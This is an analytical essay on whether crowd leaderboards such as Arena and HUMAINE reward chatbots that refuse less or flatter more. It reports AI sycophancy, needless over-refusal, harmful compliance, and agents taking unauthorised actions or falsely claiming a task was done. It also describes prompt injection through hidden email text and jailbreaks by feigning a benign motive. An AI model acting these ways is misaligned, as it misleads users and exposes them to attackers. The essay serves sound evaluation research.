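# Do crowd preference leaderboards reward models for being more exploitable?

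## How crowd leaderboards rank models and what makes a model exploitable

A crowd preference leaderboard ranks AI models by people's choices between pairs of answers. A visitor types a question, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor picks the answer they like better. A statistical procedure then turns many such choices into a score for each model. The best-known leaderboard is Arena, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, launched in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. It later became a company called LMArena, which shortened its name to Arena in January 2026.

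AI developers cite Arena scores widely and test unreleased models on the site, so its voters' tastes matter well beyond it. If voters prefer answers that agree with them, praise them or do whatever they ask, the leaderboard ranks compliant models higher than the quality of their answers warrants, and companies that want a high rank have a reason to build more of them. A stronger version of this worry is that a model that goes along easily with its user might also go along with a fraudster or with instructions hidden in an email. A model is exploitable if someone can easily use words to get it to act against its user, its operator (the business that deploys it) or the public.

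### From a vote to a ranking

The Arena has no set questions or answer key. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the platform's design, in which visitors may type any prompt they like, which brings in fresh and varied questions. The site selects two models and shows their answers side by side. The visitor votes for one, presses "tie" or "both are bad", or keeps chatting until a winner emerges. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, and under the rules in Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast while the models were anonymous count towards the ranking.

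Most of these judgments are quick. According to Chiang and colleagues, the average conversation up to January 2024 had 1.3 turns, so roughly 70% or more ended after one exchange. The mix of conversations has shifted slightly since then. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes an experiment that began in March 2026 and converts 10% of ordinary one-model chats into battles between two models. Votes from these battles have counted since May, and the battles tend to have longer queries and some earlier conversation.

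To get from votes to scores, the Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model, a method from 1952 for ranking competitors on the basis of paired contests. It gives each model *m* a single number, ξ(*m*), and assumes that the chance of one model beating another depends only on the difference between their numbers:

P(*m* beats *m′*) = 1 / (1 + e^(ξ(*m′*) − ξ(*m*)))

Two models with equal numbers each have an even chance of winning. A computer searches for the numbers that make the votes people cast most probable. Two models can be compared without being paired directly, because their results against common opponents connect them. The site pairs some models more often than others, so the fit weights each vote to cancel the uneven pairing.

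The leaderboard began with Elo ratings, the chess system, which adjusts a player's rating after every game and so gives recent games more influence. In December 2023 the Arena replaced it, on the grounds that most models, unlike chess players, stay the same from one month to the next, and the order of the votes therefore carries no information. The published scores still look like chess ratings, because the Arena rescales the fitted numbers into that range, a step it describes as "purely cosmetic". On the chess scale the formula uses powers of ten. For models A and B with scores R(A) and R(B):

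P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R(B) − R(A))/400))

A gap of 50 points gives the higher model about 57%, and a gap of 100 points about 64%. The text leaderboard that Arena (2026) published on 22 November, with 427 models and 9,241,799 votes, supplies some examples:

| Gap in points | Expected share for the higher model | Example from 22 November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | 51% | Gemini 4 Carbon (1st) against Gemini 4 Argon (2nd) |
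| 34 | 55% | Gemini 4 Carbon against Muse Spark 1.2 (15th) |
| 50 | 57% | |
| 100 | 64% | |
| 222 | 78% | Gemini 4 Carbon against Granite 4.1 8B, a small open model |

These shares count a tie as half a win and half a loss, under the rule published in December 2023. The Arena's version of the text leaderboard without ties has about 24% fewer votes per model than its default version. With that many ties, a model with a 100-point lead wins about 52 votes in 100, loses 24 and ties 24, so it wins about 68% of the votes that aren't ties.

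Every score also has a margin of error, which the Arena uses to calculate a range of possible ranks for each model. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose margins lie entirely above its own. Its worst is one plus the number of other models whose margins extend above the bottom of its own. In one snapshot of the default board, the leader scored 1,526, plus or minus 10, and the third-place model scored 1,511, plus or minus 6. Their margins overlap by one point, so the leader's possible ranks run from first to third.

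Scores at the top of the leaderboard are close, so small voter preferences can change the ranking. On 22 November, only 34 points separated first place from fifteenth. If a habit that voters like raised a model's chance of beating an equal opponent from 50% to 53%, the model would gain about 21 points, enough to lift that day's seventh-place model to second. Chiang and colleagues found that the crowd's votes agree well with those of expert raters, which is good evidence that votes mostly follow quality. But votes could still agree that well if such a habit added three percentage points to a model's chance of winning.

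The Bradley–Terry score doesn't show why people voted for a model. A model that wins because it is right more often can get the same score as one that wins because it is more pleasant. The fit can correct for a bias, but only if someone has measured it. In the votes from converted chats, the Arena found an advantage for the answer on the left and another for models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. It added a term to the formula for each advantage to keep it out of the models' scores. Style control uses the same technique to adjust for the length and formatting of answers.

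(Rigging the votes, by recruiting people or programs to favour a particular model, is a different problem, and the filter that the Arena introduced in September 2025 against statistically anomalous voters leaves an honest vote for a flattering answer untouched.)

### Three kinds of exploitability

"Exploitable" covers at least three weaknesses: prompt injection, jailbreaks and manipulation. *Behavioural AI Safety Evaluations*, a leaderboard that tests how models behave in difficult situations, groups all three under robustness. They need separate treatment here because the attacker's relation to the voter is different in each.

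One weakness is compliance with harmful requests, where the user is the attacker and someone else is the victim. The user asks for something the model's rules forbid, such as help with a fraud, and the model provides it. Often the user has to disguise the request as fiction or spread it over several messages, and such an attempt is called a jailbreak.

A model is also exploitable if it obeys instructions planted in the material it reads, an attack called indirect prompt injection. For example, a user asks an assistant to summarise the day's email, and one message contains a line, perhaps in white text on a white background, telling the assistant to forward the whole inbox to an outside address. If the assistant does so, the sender has taken control of it without interacting with it directly, and the user is the victim.

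The remaining weakness is giving way to persuasion. A model abandons a correct answer or a sound rule because someone insists, claims expertise or confidently offers a bad argument. The persuader may be a mistaken user, who then leaves with the mistake confirmed, or a customer talking a shop's chatbot into a refund the shop doesn't owe.

Users cast the votes on a crowd leaderboard, so the person making a harmful request can also be the one judging the responses. If one model complies and the other refuses, that person may vote for the one that complied, and voters do tend to mark refusals down. Votes could also reward models for being easy to persuade, since a user who argues with a model may well enjoy winning. But conversations on the Arena are short, so few votes can follow an extended argument.

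Planted instructions are an exception to this pattern, because obeying the attacker conflicts with pleasing the user. Someone who asks for a summary of their email does not want their inbox forwarded, and if they notice, they are unlikely to vote for the assistant that forwarded it. At face value, votes should therefore favour models that ignore planted text, at least in the rare battles where any appears.

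Votes could still do damage if training on people's preferences teaches a model to act on anything that looks like an instruction, whatever its source, rather than to serve the user. Such a model would please users in ordinary chat, where nearly all instructions are theirs, but would wrongly follow instructions in other people's documents. Researchers can find out which habit preference training teaches by testing models with prompt injections, but not by examining the voting procedure.

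In October 2026 the Arena added an Alignment Index, separate from its text ranking, which collects some evidence of misbehaviour without using votes. It counts failures in real sessions with AI agents (models that carry out tasks with tools), such as unauthorised actions and deceptive claims to have finished a job.

### The four links in the claim

The claim that a crowd leaderboard rewards exploitable models joins four smaller claims:

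1. Voters favour some trait, such as agreeing with the user or rarely refusing.
2. The ranking reflects that trait: it moves scores enough to change who stands above whom.
3. Developers train their models towards the trait, whether to climb the ranking or because they train on similar votes.
4. The trait makes a model easier to exploit.

Each of these can be true while the next is false. For example, voters might enjoy praise, but if every leading model praises them equally, the ranking won't show that preference. Models do differ a great deal in some kinds of agreeableness. Arena (2026) tested more than 80 models on BullshitBench, a set of questions built on nonsensical premises, and the share of cases in which a model clearly challenged the premise ranged from 2% to 91%. Differences that wide could affect a ranking if voters care about the trait.

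The trait's effect also depends on how often it comes into play. Up to January 2024, a moderation filter flagged about 3% of requests on the Arena as unsafe. If one of two otherwise equal models won every vote on such requests, its overall share would rise from 50% to 51.5%, a gain of about 10 rating points. That could change a few places near the top, but it couldn't move a mediocre model to first place. Agreement and praise can appear in almost any conversation, so their possible effect is larger.

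Arena's published policies make it easy for developers to train models towards votes. Under its policy of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a developer may enter several unreleased variants of a model under anonymous labels. Each variant stays in until it has at least 1,000 votes, unless the developer withdraws it, and the developer then receives the results privately. Arena also shares conversation data from these tests to help developers improve their models. It discloses in *How It Works* that developers receive some of visitors' feedback, and in 2025 LMArena told its users that their preferences "have already changed how models are trained". That last claim should be treated with some caution, because the company sells evaluations to AI developers and has an interest in appearing influential. The policies also don't show which traits developers have reinforced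 by training towards votes.

Critics object to private testing because a company can enter many variants and publish only the luckiest. The Arena replied that the gain from luck is small, around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that it shrinks to zero as new votes arrive. This is a reasonable answer about luck, but it doesn't address gains from appealing to voters' taste. If one variant scores higher because it flatters people, the next thousand voters will enjoy the flattery too, and the gain will last. The Arena also claimed that any sizeable boost must come from "substantial model improvements", which is true only if everything voters prefer counts as an improvement.

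Votes cannot establish the remaining link, between the trait and exploitability, however many are collected. Testing that link requires attacking the models and comparing the ones that give in with the ones voters prefer.

### A distorted ranking and a pull on training

A leaderboard could do harm in two ways, which would produce different evidence. The first is a distorted ranking, in which one model ranks above another because it is more agreeable, although its answers are no better. This misleads anyone who chooses a model by rank. It can happen even if no developer trained for agreeableness, since models differ in manner for many reasons.

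Pressure on training affects all the models together, and the scores can't show a change that every model shares equally. Suppose three models score 1,500, 1,480 and 1,450, and each company makes its model more flattering by an amount worth 30 points. The gaps are still 20 and 30 points, so the predicted win rates and the ranking stay the same, because the formula uses only the differences between scores. Chiang and colleagues make the same point mathematically: adding a constant to every coefficient changes nothing, so they can set one model's coefficient to zero and measure the rest from there.

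Many older models remain on the leaderboard, which offers a partial check. If every new model became more flattering, the gap in scores between new and old models would widen. It would also widen if new models simply got better, as they certainly have, and the scores can't show how much of the gap comes from each cause. Evidence that the leaderboard influences training has to come from outside the ranking. Researchers can give the same prompts to earlier and later models and measure how often each gives in to the user. A better test is to train two copies of one model, only one of them on preference data, and compare the results.

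A weak relation between rank and exploitability would therefore count against a distorted ranking, but it wouldn't rule out that models in general have become more compliant.

### The capability confound

Large differences in ability between models also complicate comparisons of rank and exploitability. More capable models write better answers and win more votes, and they may also be better at spotting tricks. A researcher comparing many models could therefore find that the popular ones are harder to exploit, even if votes do reward a trait that makes models easier to exploit.

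A little algebra shows how. Let C stand for a model's capability and A for its agreeableness, and suppose that both matter in a simple additive way, with positive weights *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*:

Arena score = *a*C + *b*A

Vulnerability = −*c*C + *d*A

If capability and agreeableness vary independently from model to model, the covariance of score and vulnerability (a measure of whether they rise and fall together) is

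−*ac* × Var(C) + *bd* × Var(A)

where Var stands for the amount of variation across the models in the comparison. The suspicion about leaderboards concerns the second term: voters reward agreeableness (*b*), and agreeableness makes a model vulnerable (*d*). But the first term has the opposite sign, and it grows with the spread in capability. A board that runs from 2023's small open models to the current frontier has a vast spread in capability, so the first term can easily swamp the second.

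Capability can also confound the comparison in the opposite direction. More capable models follow instructions more accurately, and for some attacks that may include the attacker's instructions. In that case −*c* becomes positive, and popular models look more vulnerable even if agreeableness plays no part. A correlation between rank and vulnerability, whether positive or negative, is therefore hard to interpret without controlling for capability.

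*Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) evaluated 24 frontier models in 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours, from honesty to resistance to manipulation. Models that do well on one behaviour tend to do well on others, and a factor analysis (a search for common causes behind many correlated measures) found one general factor that accounts for much of the variation between models. The paper also cites Ren and colleagues (2024), who found that many safety benchmarks track general capability. Some broad quality of a model therefore seems to influence many separate test results, so a correlation between any two of them is weak evidence that one causes the other.

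The cleanest remedy is to compare two versions of the same model that were trained differently but are about equally capable. Var(C) is then close to zero, so the remaining variation mostly reflects the difference in training. The results are harder to generalize, because a pair of versions is a single case and companies usually change several things at once between versions.

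## How Arena voters treat refusals

Refusals offer the simplest test of whether voters reward compliance. Models usually refuse explicitly, so researchers can find refusals in the Arena's published votes and count how often they win.

### What a refusal costs

Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, made this count on 57,477 comparisons between models from 2023 and 2024. Pasch kept only the 49,938 comparisons, about 86%, that ended after one exchange, partly because later messages might contain jailbreak attempts.

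To find refusals, Pasch searched for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "as an AI model", then labelled 3,500 answers by hand and trained a small language model, RoBERTa-Large, to label the rest. A refusal is ethical if the model declines because the request is illegal, unsafe or inappropriate, and technical if the model lacks the information or ability to answer, such as live data for today's gold price. Pasch calls an answer a disclaimer if the model states either kind of reservation but attempts the task anyway. The classifier matched the hand labels on 88% of the answers held back for testing, which is good for five categories but leaves some error in every figure below.

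| Kind of answer | Share of all answers | Won | Lost | Tied | Won, leaving ties out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 87.2% | 36% | 33% | 31% | 52% |
| Ethical disclaimer | 1.2% | 38% | 34% | 28% | 53% |
| Technical disclaimer | 5.7% | 30% | 39% | 31% | 43% |
| Technical refusal | 3.2% | 16% | 46% | 39% | 26% |
| Ethical refusal | 2.7% | 8% | 51% | 41% | 14% |

These rates are averages over all opponents, including those that also refused. When the other model gave a normal answer, an ethical refusal won only 4% of the time and a technical refusal 13%. Answers with an ethical disclaimer won 27% of the time, so voters accept moral commentary much more readily if the model then does the task.

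Some of the gap could have other causes. Models that refuse often may be weaker in general, and refusals tend to be short, which voters dislike in any answer. Pasch ran a regression that adjusts for both models, the length of both answers and how closely each one follows the prompt. An ethical refusal still lowered the chance of winning by 37 percentage points, and a technical refusal lowered it by 21.

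The regression doesn't fully adjust for the prompt, though, and prompts that draw refusals are unusual in many ways. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, points out that Pasch makes no causal adjustment, and offers a method for making one. Chatbots' answers are partly random, so the same model sometimes refuses a prompt and sometimes answers a nearly identical one. Kireyev used this as a natural experiment in two large public collections of ordinary chats, and checked whether the user sent another message after the model's first answer. A refusal cut the share of users who did so by 3 to 17 percentage points in seven of the thirteen combinations of model and data that gave precise estimates. Kireyev found no clear effect in the other six.

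People dislike refusals outside the Arena too, at least with some models, but the effect on their behaviour is smaller and less consistent than you would expect from the votes. One reason may be that Arena voters see the refusal next to another model's answer. Another may be that votes and behaviour measure different things, since an annoyed user may stay to rephrase the request.

### From lost votes to lost points

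Suppose two models are equally good, and one of them starts to refuse a further 5% of prompts on ethical grounds. Leaving ties out, a normal answer wins 52% of votes and an ethical refusal 14%, a difference of nearly 39 points. On 5% of prompts that costs 0.05 × 39, or about 1.9 points of win rate. The stricter model now wins 48.1% of decided votes against its twin, and the chess-scale formula turns this into a gap of

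400 × log₁₀(51.9 / 48.1) ≈ 13 Arena points.

How much a refusal loses depends on how ties are counted. Refusals tie more often than normal answers do, and the Arena's default leaderboard counts a tie as half a win. Under that rule, a refusal scores 28.5% and a normal answer 51.5%, and the loss shrinks to about 8 points. After Pasch adjusts for what the opponent did, the loss is back up to about 12 points.

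A further 5% is a large increase, since ethical refusals made up under 3% of the answers in Pasch's data. The model in the example therefore refuses almost three times as often as the average model. Even so, a 13-point loss could move it down several places near the top of the leaderboard, where scores are close.

The calculation also assumes that voters in 2026 punish refusals as much as voters did in 2023 and 2024, and that leading models still differ in how often they refuse.

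### Sensitive prompts and better wording

Voters take some account of what the model refused. Pasch ran the prompts behind the ethical refusals through OpenAI's Moderation API, an automatic filter for harmful content, which flagged 30% of them. Refusals of flagged prompts won 11% of comparisons and lost 43%, while refusals of unflagged prompts won 7% and lost 55%.

The type of content also mattered. When the filter flagged a prompt as illicit, meaning it concerned wrongdoing, the refusal won 15% of the time and lost 34%. Refusals of hateful prompts won 17% of the time, though there were only 41 of them. Refusals of sexual or violent prompts did worst, winning 5% of the time and losing 57%. Voters were thus more forgiving where the case for refusing was clearer, but refusals lost more often than they won in every category.

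Longer ethical refusals also tended to do better. An increase of one standard deviation in length went with a rise of 9 percentage points in the win rate, which is large when the average is 8%. Long refusals often give a reason or suggest an alternative. Refusals that stayed closer to the subject of the prompt also won more often, by 1.6 points per standard deviation. For technical refusals, length made no clear difference. A developer could therefore recover some votes by replacing one-line apologies with longer refusals, without answering any more harmful requests.

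### Searching the votes without a hypothesis

Pasch set out to study refusals. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) instead presents a method for finding whatever distinguishes winning answers from losing ones. The method identified refusal as the strongest influence on Arena votes.

The method has three steps. It first converts each answer into an embedding, a long list of numbers representing its meaning, and subtracts one answer's embedding from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that describes complicated data using a few features at a time, then learns 32 features from these differences. About four are active in any given pair. The method does not use the votes at this stage.

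Next, a language model looks at five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes the difference in plain English, for example "uses emojis". A second language model applies that description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers keep the description only if it reliably matches the feature. Finally, a regression estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning, holding the difference in length constant.

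Movva and colleagues applied this to seven sets of human preferences, including two large releases of Arena votes. According to *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026), the newer release holds about 136,000 votes on 53 models, cast between April and July 2025. The data therefore extend well past the period Pasch covered. The researchers kept only English prompts and removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding.

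Of the 22 Arena features with reliable descriptions, seven had a statistically significant effect on votes. "Refuses user's request" had the largest effect, lowering the win rate by 31 points. Cautious, noncommittal framing lowered it by 21 points, and avoiding sexual descriptions or roleplay lowered it by 14. Headings, lists and bold type raised it by 19.

The 31 points are the difference in win rate between the answer with more refusal in it and its rival, so in a two-way vote the first won roughly 35% of the time and the second 65%. That is a milder penalty than Pasch found. The feature probably covers more than refusals, because it is active in 16% of pairs, while Movva and colleagues' language-model judge found an explicit refusal in only 8.8%. Holding length constant also removes the part of the penalty that comes from refusals being short.

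Not everyone who rates chatbots shares Arena voters' dislike of refusals. In HH-RLHF, a collection of preferences that Anthropic released in 2022, answers that went along with violent or illegal requests had a win rate 14 points lower. In a safety data set from Peking University, the win rate was 34 points lower for answers that fulfilled harmful requests. Unlike the people who rate answers for such projects, Arena visitors mostly judge replies to their own requests, which may explain much of their aversion to refusals.

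### A reward model that prefers the unsafe answer

Movva and colleagues also trained a reward model, based on Meta's small Llama-3.2-3B, to predict which answer Arena voters would choose. They then ran it on RewardBench 2, which checks whether a reward model gives the best answer the highest score. On the safety questions, the reward model was right 8.9% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. A score that far below chance means the model had learned to consistently prefer wrong answers, not just to ignore safety.

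The researchers then swapped the winner and loser in the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest. A reward model trained on the altered votes scored 46.2% on safety, so it still chose the safe answer less than half the time. Its results in other areas, including maths and following instructions, changed by no more than the margin of error. A small, identifiable group of votes therefore caused much of the safety problem, and a developer can easily correct them.

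This is direct evidence that training on raw Arena votes teaches models to comply with harmful requests. Movva and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Ivison and colleagues (2024) that found chatbots trained on Arena data became less safe. This evidence doesn't show how companies use the votes. A developer can filter them, mix them with safety data or use them only to choose between finished models.

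### The adjusted ranking

When Movva and colleagues reversed the 1,000 votes and recalculated the scores of 30 models, 16 of the scores changed by at least 50 points. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, while Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell five places. Newer models with high scores tended to lose the most points, which the researchers take as a sign that those models refuse less often.

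These shifts are far larger than the 8 to 13 points in the worked example, and part of the reason is the correction itself. Reversing a vote does more than cancel the penalty for refusing, because it gives the model that refused a win. Imagine a model with 500 wins and 500 losses, in which 100 of the losses came from refusals:

- If the analyst deletes those 100 votes, the model has won 500 of 900, or 55.6%, and gains about 39 points.
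- If the analyst reverses them, it has won 600 of 1,000, or 60%, and gains about 70 points.

Reversing the votes therefore shifts scores almost twice as much as leaving them out. Movva and colleagues don't report a ranking without those votes, but by the same arithmetic, Claude 3.5 Sonnet would probably have gained about 65 points instead of 112, and a 50-point move would have been about 27.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's gain of 112 points means that around 16% of its decided votes changed sides. Only 1,000 votes changed in total, so it can hardly have had more than 6,000 or 7,000 decided votes in this data. The same correction would have a weaker effect on the full leaderboard, which includes the maths and coding questions that the researchers removed, because models seldom have reason to refuse such questions.

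A vote against a refusal should be reversed if the model was right to refuse and the other answer was harmful, and should stand if the refusal was needless. Deleting the vote suits someone who wants the leaderboard to measure quality and leave safety to other tests.

Movva and colleagues print four of the pairs in which the feature was strongest, and all four are requests for fiction. One asks for an interview with a plane-crash survivor who has apparently eaten the other passengers, and another asks for a cartoon script about a character's indigestion. Some of the others are sexual, and one hints at sex with an animal. Many companies would want their models to decline some of these requests, but none asks for help with a crime. Counting every such refusal as a win therefore overstates the distortion. The ranking shows that votes on refusals can move models a long way, but a fair correction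 would probably move them half as far as the published one, or less.

### Toxic answers and weaker models

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern with a different method in *EVALTREE*. Their method sorts a benchmark's prompts into a tree of increasingly specific skills and ranks the models separately at each branch. When they applied it to Arena votes on 64 models, two small open models, Zephyr-7B-β and Alpaca 13B, ranked well above GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 on a branch about "inclusive, ethical, and strategic communication".

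The branch contained many toxic requests. OpenAI's filter flagged 19.5% of its prompts, compared with 4.7% in the full dataset. Voters in this branch tended to choose the small models' toxic replies over the larger models' refusals.

Zeng and colleagues then looked at every pair in the data in which the filter flagged only one answer as toxic. Voters preferred the toxic answer in 50.9% of these pairs and the clean answer in about 28%, with ties making up the other 21% or so. Excluding ties, the toxic answer won about 64% of the time, the same share that a 100-point lead would give it. Within the odd branch, it won 86.8% of pairs and lost 2.6%. Those percentages fit 33 wins and one loss in 38 pairs, so this larger gap may rest on very few votes.

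Clean answers did better here than ethical refusals did in Pasch's data, where a refusal beat a normal answer only 4% of the time. Many of the clean answers presumably helped the user without being toxic. This suggests that voters dislike refusals more than they like toxic material. They also seem to have some taste for sexual content, since the penalty for avoiding sexual descriptions remained when Movva and colleagues removed every pair with an explicit refusal.

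A chatbot with a strict moderation policy can therefore lose votes to weaker competitors. *User preferences for large language model refusals* (Kireyev and Vitorino, 2025) uses Arena votes to estimate an economic model of the chatbot market. In the model, users decide whether to make a risky request and which chatbot would answer it best, given that some will refuse. Proprietary chatbots give better answers and hold larger market shares, but they also refuse more, which lets lower-quality open chatbots compete for risky requests. Under this model, a rule imposing the same moderation policy on all chatbots could concentrate the market further in favour of the proprietary companies.

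The same mechanism distorts a leaderboard's ranking, since a weaker model gains on a stronger one by refusing less. The market shares are less certain because they rest on the assumption that votes on a free website are a guide to which product people would use. In about half the cases that could be measured well, Kireyev's later study of ordinary chats found no clear loss of users after a refusal.

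### Are the refusals needless?

Defenders of the voters can reply that models refuse far too much, and that voting against a needless refusal rewards a better answer. Pasch's data partly support this. The filter flagged only 30% of the prompts that drew ethical refusals, and the unflagged ones included light-hearted jokes and questions about cheating in video games.

Refusing more often also doesn't make a model safer. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) sorts answers into refusals, safe compliance and unsafe compliance, and so separates two failures that a single refusal rate would blur together. One is over-refusal, or declining when there is no need. The other is harmful compliance. Two older open models show how far apart these can be:

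| Model | Benchmark | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Airavata-7B | OR-Bench | 40.7% | 11.7% |
| Baichuan2-7B | OR-Bench | 5.6% | 13.5% |
| Airavata-7B | ToxiGen | 50.0% | 4.2% |
| Baichuan2-7B | ToxiGen | 23.1% | 0.2% |

On OR-Bench, a test designed to provoke needless refusals, Airavata over-refused about seven times as often as Baichuan2, but their rates of harmful compliance were too close to tell apart. On ToxiGen, a test of toxic content about social groups, Airavata did worse on both measures. Voters who preferred Baichuan2 because it refused less would have been choosing the safer model.

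Some of the penalty Arena voters give refusals is surely deserved, but when a refusal loses, the vote doesn't show whether the winning answer gave dangerous instructions or handled a delicate question sensibly.

But needless refusals can't explain all of it. If voters objected only to those, refusals of clearly illicit requests should win at least as often as they lose, but in Pasch's data they lost more than twice as often as they won. The 70% figure also probably makes voters look too reasonable, since Zeng and colleagues warn that the filter may leave many toxic prompts unflagged.

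A controlled experiment supports the same conclusion. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) asked 480 people to rate eight chatbot answers each. Every question was neutral on its face, and the researchers gave the participant a motive for asking it. For instance, a participant asking for classic jokes might be a humorist compiling a coffee-table book or might want jokes to use against a particular group. The answers ranged from a flat refusal, through a refusal with reasons and an offer of something related, to partial and then full compliance.

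Participants liked full compliance best, whatever their motive. Partial compliance, which gives general information on the subject but leaves out the specific details someone could act on, came second. It lowered ratings such as helpfulness and satisfaction less than half as much as a flat refusal did. Zheng and colleagues conclude that developers should put less effort into guessing a user's intentions and more into writing better refusals.

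Partial compliance might not do as well on the Arena. The study's participants, all in the United States, were playing a role and saw one answer at a time, whereas an Arena voter would see the vague answer next to a complete one. The approach also works partly by hiding from users that the answer is deliberately incomplete, which may please them without serving them. The study does not show that people want real help with wrongdoing, because the researchers made sure that none of the answers was harmful.

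The same study suggests that developers' reward models may not rate responses the way the crowd does. Zheng and colleagues tested five widely used reward models, along with GPT-4o as a judge. Several of them scored flat refusal highest when the user's motive was malicious, and partial compliance often came last. However, two reward models ranked full compliance first on openly harmful questions, whatever the motive. Chatbots trained on these different scores would respond quite differently, so Arena voters' dislike of refusals need not spread to every chatbot.

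### From plain requests to attacks

A model that answers a direct harmful request is exploitable in one sense, but it isn't necessarily weak under attack. One model might refuse any request that contains an alarming word, then comply as soon as the user rephrases it. Another might write crude fiction freely but keep refusing the few requests that could do serious harm, however hard the user pushes.

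Neither Pasch nor Movva and colleagues tested this. Pasch excluded longer conversations, where jailbreaks are most likely. Movva and colleagues measured a reward model's choices on direct requests and did not attack a chatbot.

Another result bears loosely on the connection. Zheng and colleagues gave nine language models the questions from their experiment, sometimes with a benign motive attached and sometimes with a malicious one. The models often complied when the motive was benign and refused in various ways when it was malicious. A user with bad intentions could therefore get further by lying about them, which is a very simple jailbreak. But the researchers didn't check whether the models that voters like best are the easiest to deceive.

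In one set of risky conversations with GPT-3.5 Turbo from Kireyev's chat logs, users appeared more likely to continue after a refusal than after an answer, although the margin of error was too wide to be sure. Kireyev attributes this to persistent users who kept retrying the refused request. Votes on a single exchange reflect only the first refusal, not what happens when the user tries again.

A researcher could use Movva and colleagues' altered votes to test whether training on voters' preferences about plain requests also makes a chatbot easier to jailbreak. The researcher would train two copies of one chatbot, the first on the original Arena votes and the second on the version with 1,000 votes reversed, then try the same jailbreaks on both to see whether the first copy gives in more often. Planted instructions would need a separate test.

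## How much flattery wins in the HUMAINE comparisons

Voters may also reward flattery, which can appear in far more conversations than refusals do. The most detailed measurement of that reward comes from HUMAINE, a crowd preference leaderboard owned by Prolific, which recruits people for online studies.

### A paid panel instead of visitors

A HUMAINE participant picks a topic and chats with two unnamed models side by side. Each message goes to both models, so the two conversations differ only in what the models write. The participant then chooses an overall winner and compares the models on task performance, communication style, fluidity, and trust and ethics.

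*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes an earlier run with 28 models. Prolific paid participants £9 an hour and required at least three turns of conversation. The median conversation had six turns, while the average on Arena is little more than one. An algorithm paired models whose result was hard to predict, because those votes are the most informative.

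Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* covers results up to June 2026, with 51 models, 23,707 people in the UK and the US, and 50,769 decided votes. Its headline is that the crowd rewards substance over flattery by 2.5 to 1. This is the ratio of wins by more effective answers that were neither longer nor more flattering to wins by less effective answers that were padded or flattering.

Prolific has a commercial interest in that headline, because it sells access to study participants and benefits if people trust their preferences. According to Prolific's *What is your pricing?*, corporate clients pay a fee of about 43% on top of what participants earn, and Prolific advertises a pool of more than 200,000 people, some of them verified for AI training and evaluation work. But Prolific also found that its participants reward flattery, and that finding is a little easier to believe because it is less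 convenient for the company.

### The reward in rating points

The 2.5 to 1 ratio doesn't show how much flattery adds to a model's chance of winning. To estimate that, Prolific had an AI judge score the conversations on fourteen features. One is sycophancy, which Prolific also describes as ungrounded praise. Another is goal achievement, which Prolific treats as the measure of substance. A regression then relates the scores to the votes. In simplified form, for answers from models A and B:

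log-odds that A wins = *s*(A) − *s*(B) + β × (*F*(A) − *F*(B))

Here *s* is a model's general strength, as in the Bradley–Terry formula, *F* is the answer's score on the feature, and β measures what the feature adds. Prolific reports β as an odds ratio, e^β, which is the factor by which the odds of winning are multiplied when one answer's advantage on the feature grows by a standard deviation. The pooled regression leaves out the two strength terms.

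An odds ratio converts into rating points on the chess scale as 400 × log₁₀(odds ratio):

| Feature | Pooled odds ratio | In points | Odds ratio with model strength fixed | In points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Substance | 1.49 | +69 | 1.28 | +43 |
| Sycophancy | 1.33 | +50 | 1.12 | +20 |
| Length | 0.94 | −11 | 0.96 | −7 |

With strength held fixed, flattery is worth a little under half as much as substance. It multiplies the odds of winning a decided vote by 1.12, which raises the chance of winning from 50% to about 53%. The margin of error runs from 1.10 to 1.15, or 17 to 24 Elo points, so the effect is very unlikely to be due to chance.

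A model would gain the full 20 points only if it were a standard deviation more flattering than its opponent in every battle. If the gaps between answers follow a bell curve, only about one pair in three differs by at least that much in either direction. A model that was on average half a standard deviation more flattering would gain about 10 points, close to what it would lose by refusing another 5% of prompts.

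Votes depend mostly on factors other than flattery. Even using every feature it could extract, Prolific predicted the winner correctly only about 66% of the time.

### Why the pooled figure is too high

Pooling comparisons across models inflates the measured reward for flattery if the models that flatter more also win more for other reasons. Suppose flattery has no effect, and a strong model beats a weak one 70% of the time. The strong model flatters in 60% of its answers and the weak one in 20%. When exactly one answer in a pair flatters, it usually comes from the strong model, so the flattering answer wins 64% of the time. An analyst who ignored which model wrote which answer would wrongly conclude that flattery helps answers win.

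The strength terms remove this error by accounting for the strong model's general advantage. The regression then estimates β from how results change when the same models flatter more or less than usual. In HUMAINE, adding the strength terms reduces the pooled effect by about 60%.

Prolific attributes the inflation to "weak models that happen to be sycophantic", but such models would lower the figure. If the weak model in the example flattered in 60% of its answers and the strong one in 20%, the flattering answer would win only 36% of the time, and flattery would seem to hurt an answer's chances. For pooling to raise the figure from 20 points to 50, the stronger models must have scored as more flattering on average, at least in the pairs that people saw. Prolific doesn't release the conversations, so outsiders can't rescore them to check.

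Errors by the AI judge could also explain part of the drop. Random errors in a score shrink its measured effect, and they shrink it more once the regression removes the stable differences between models, because error then makes up more of the remaining variation. The true reward may therefore be somewhat above 20 points.

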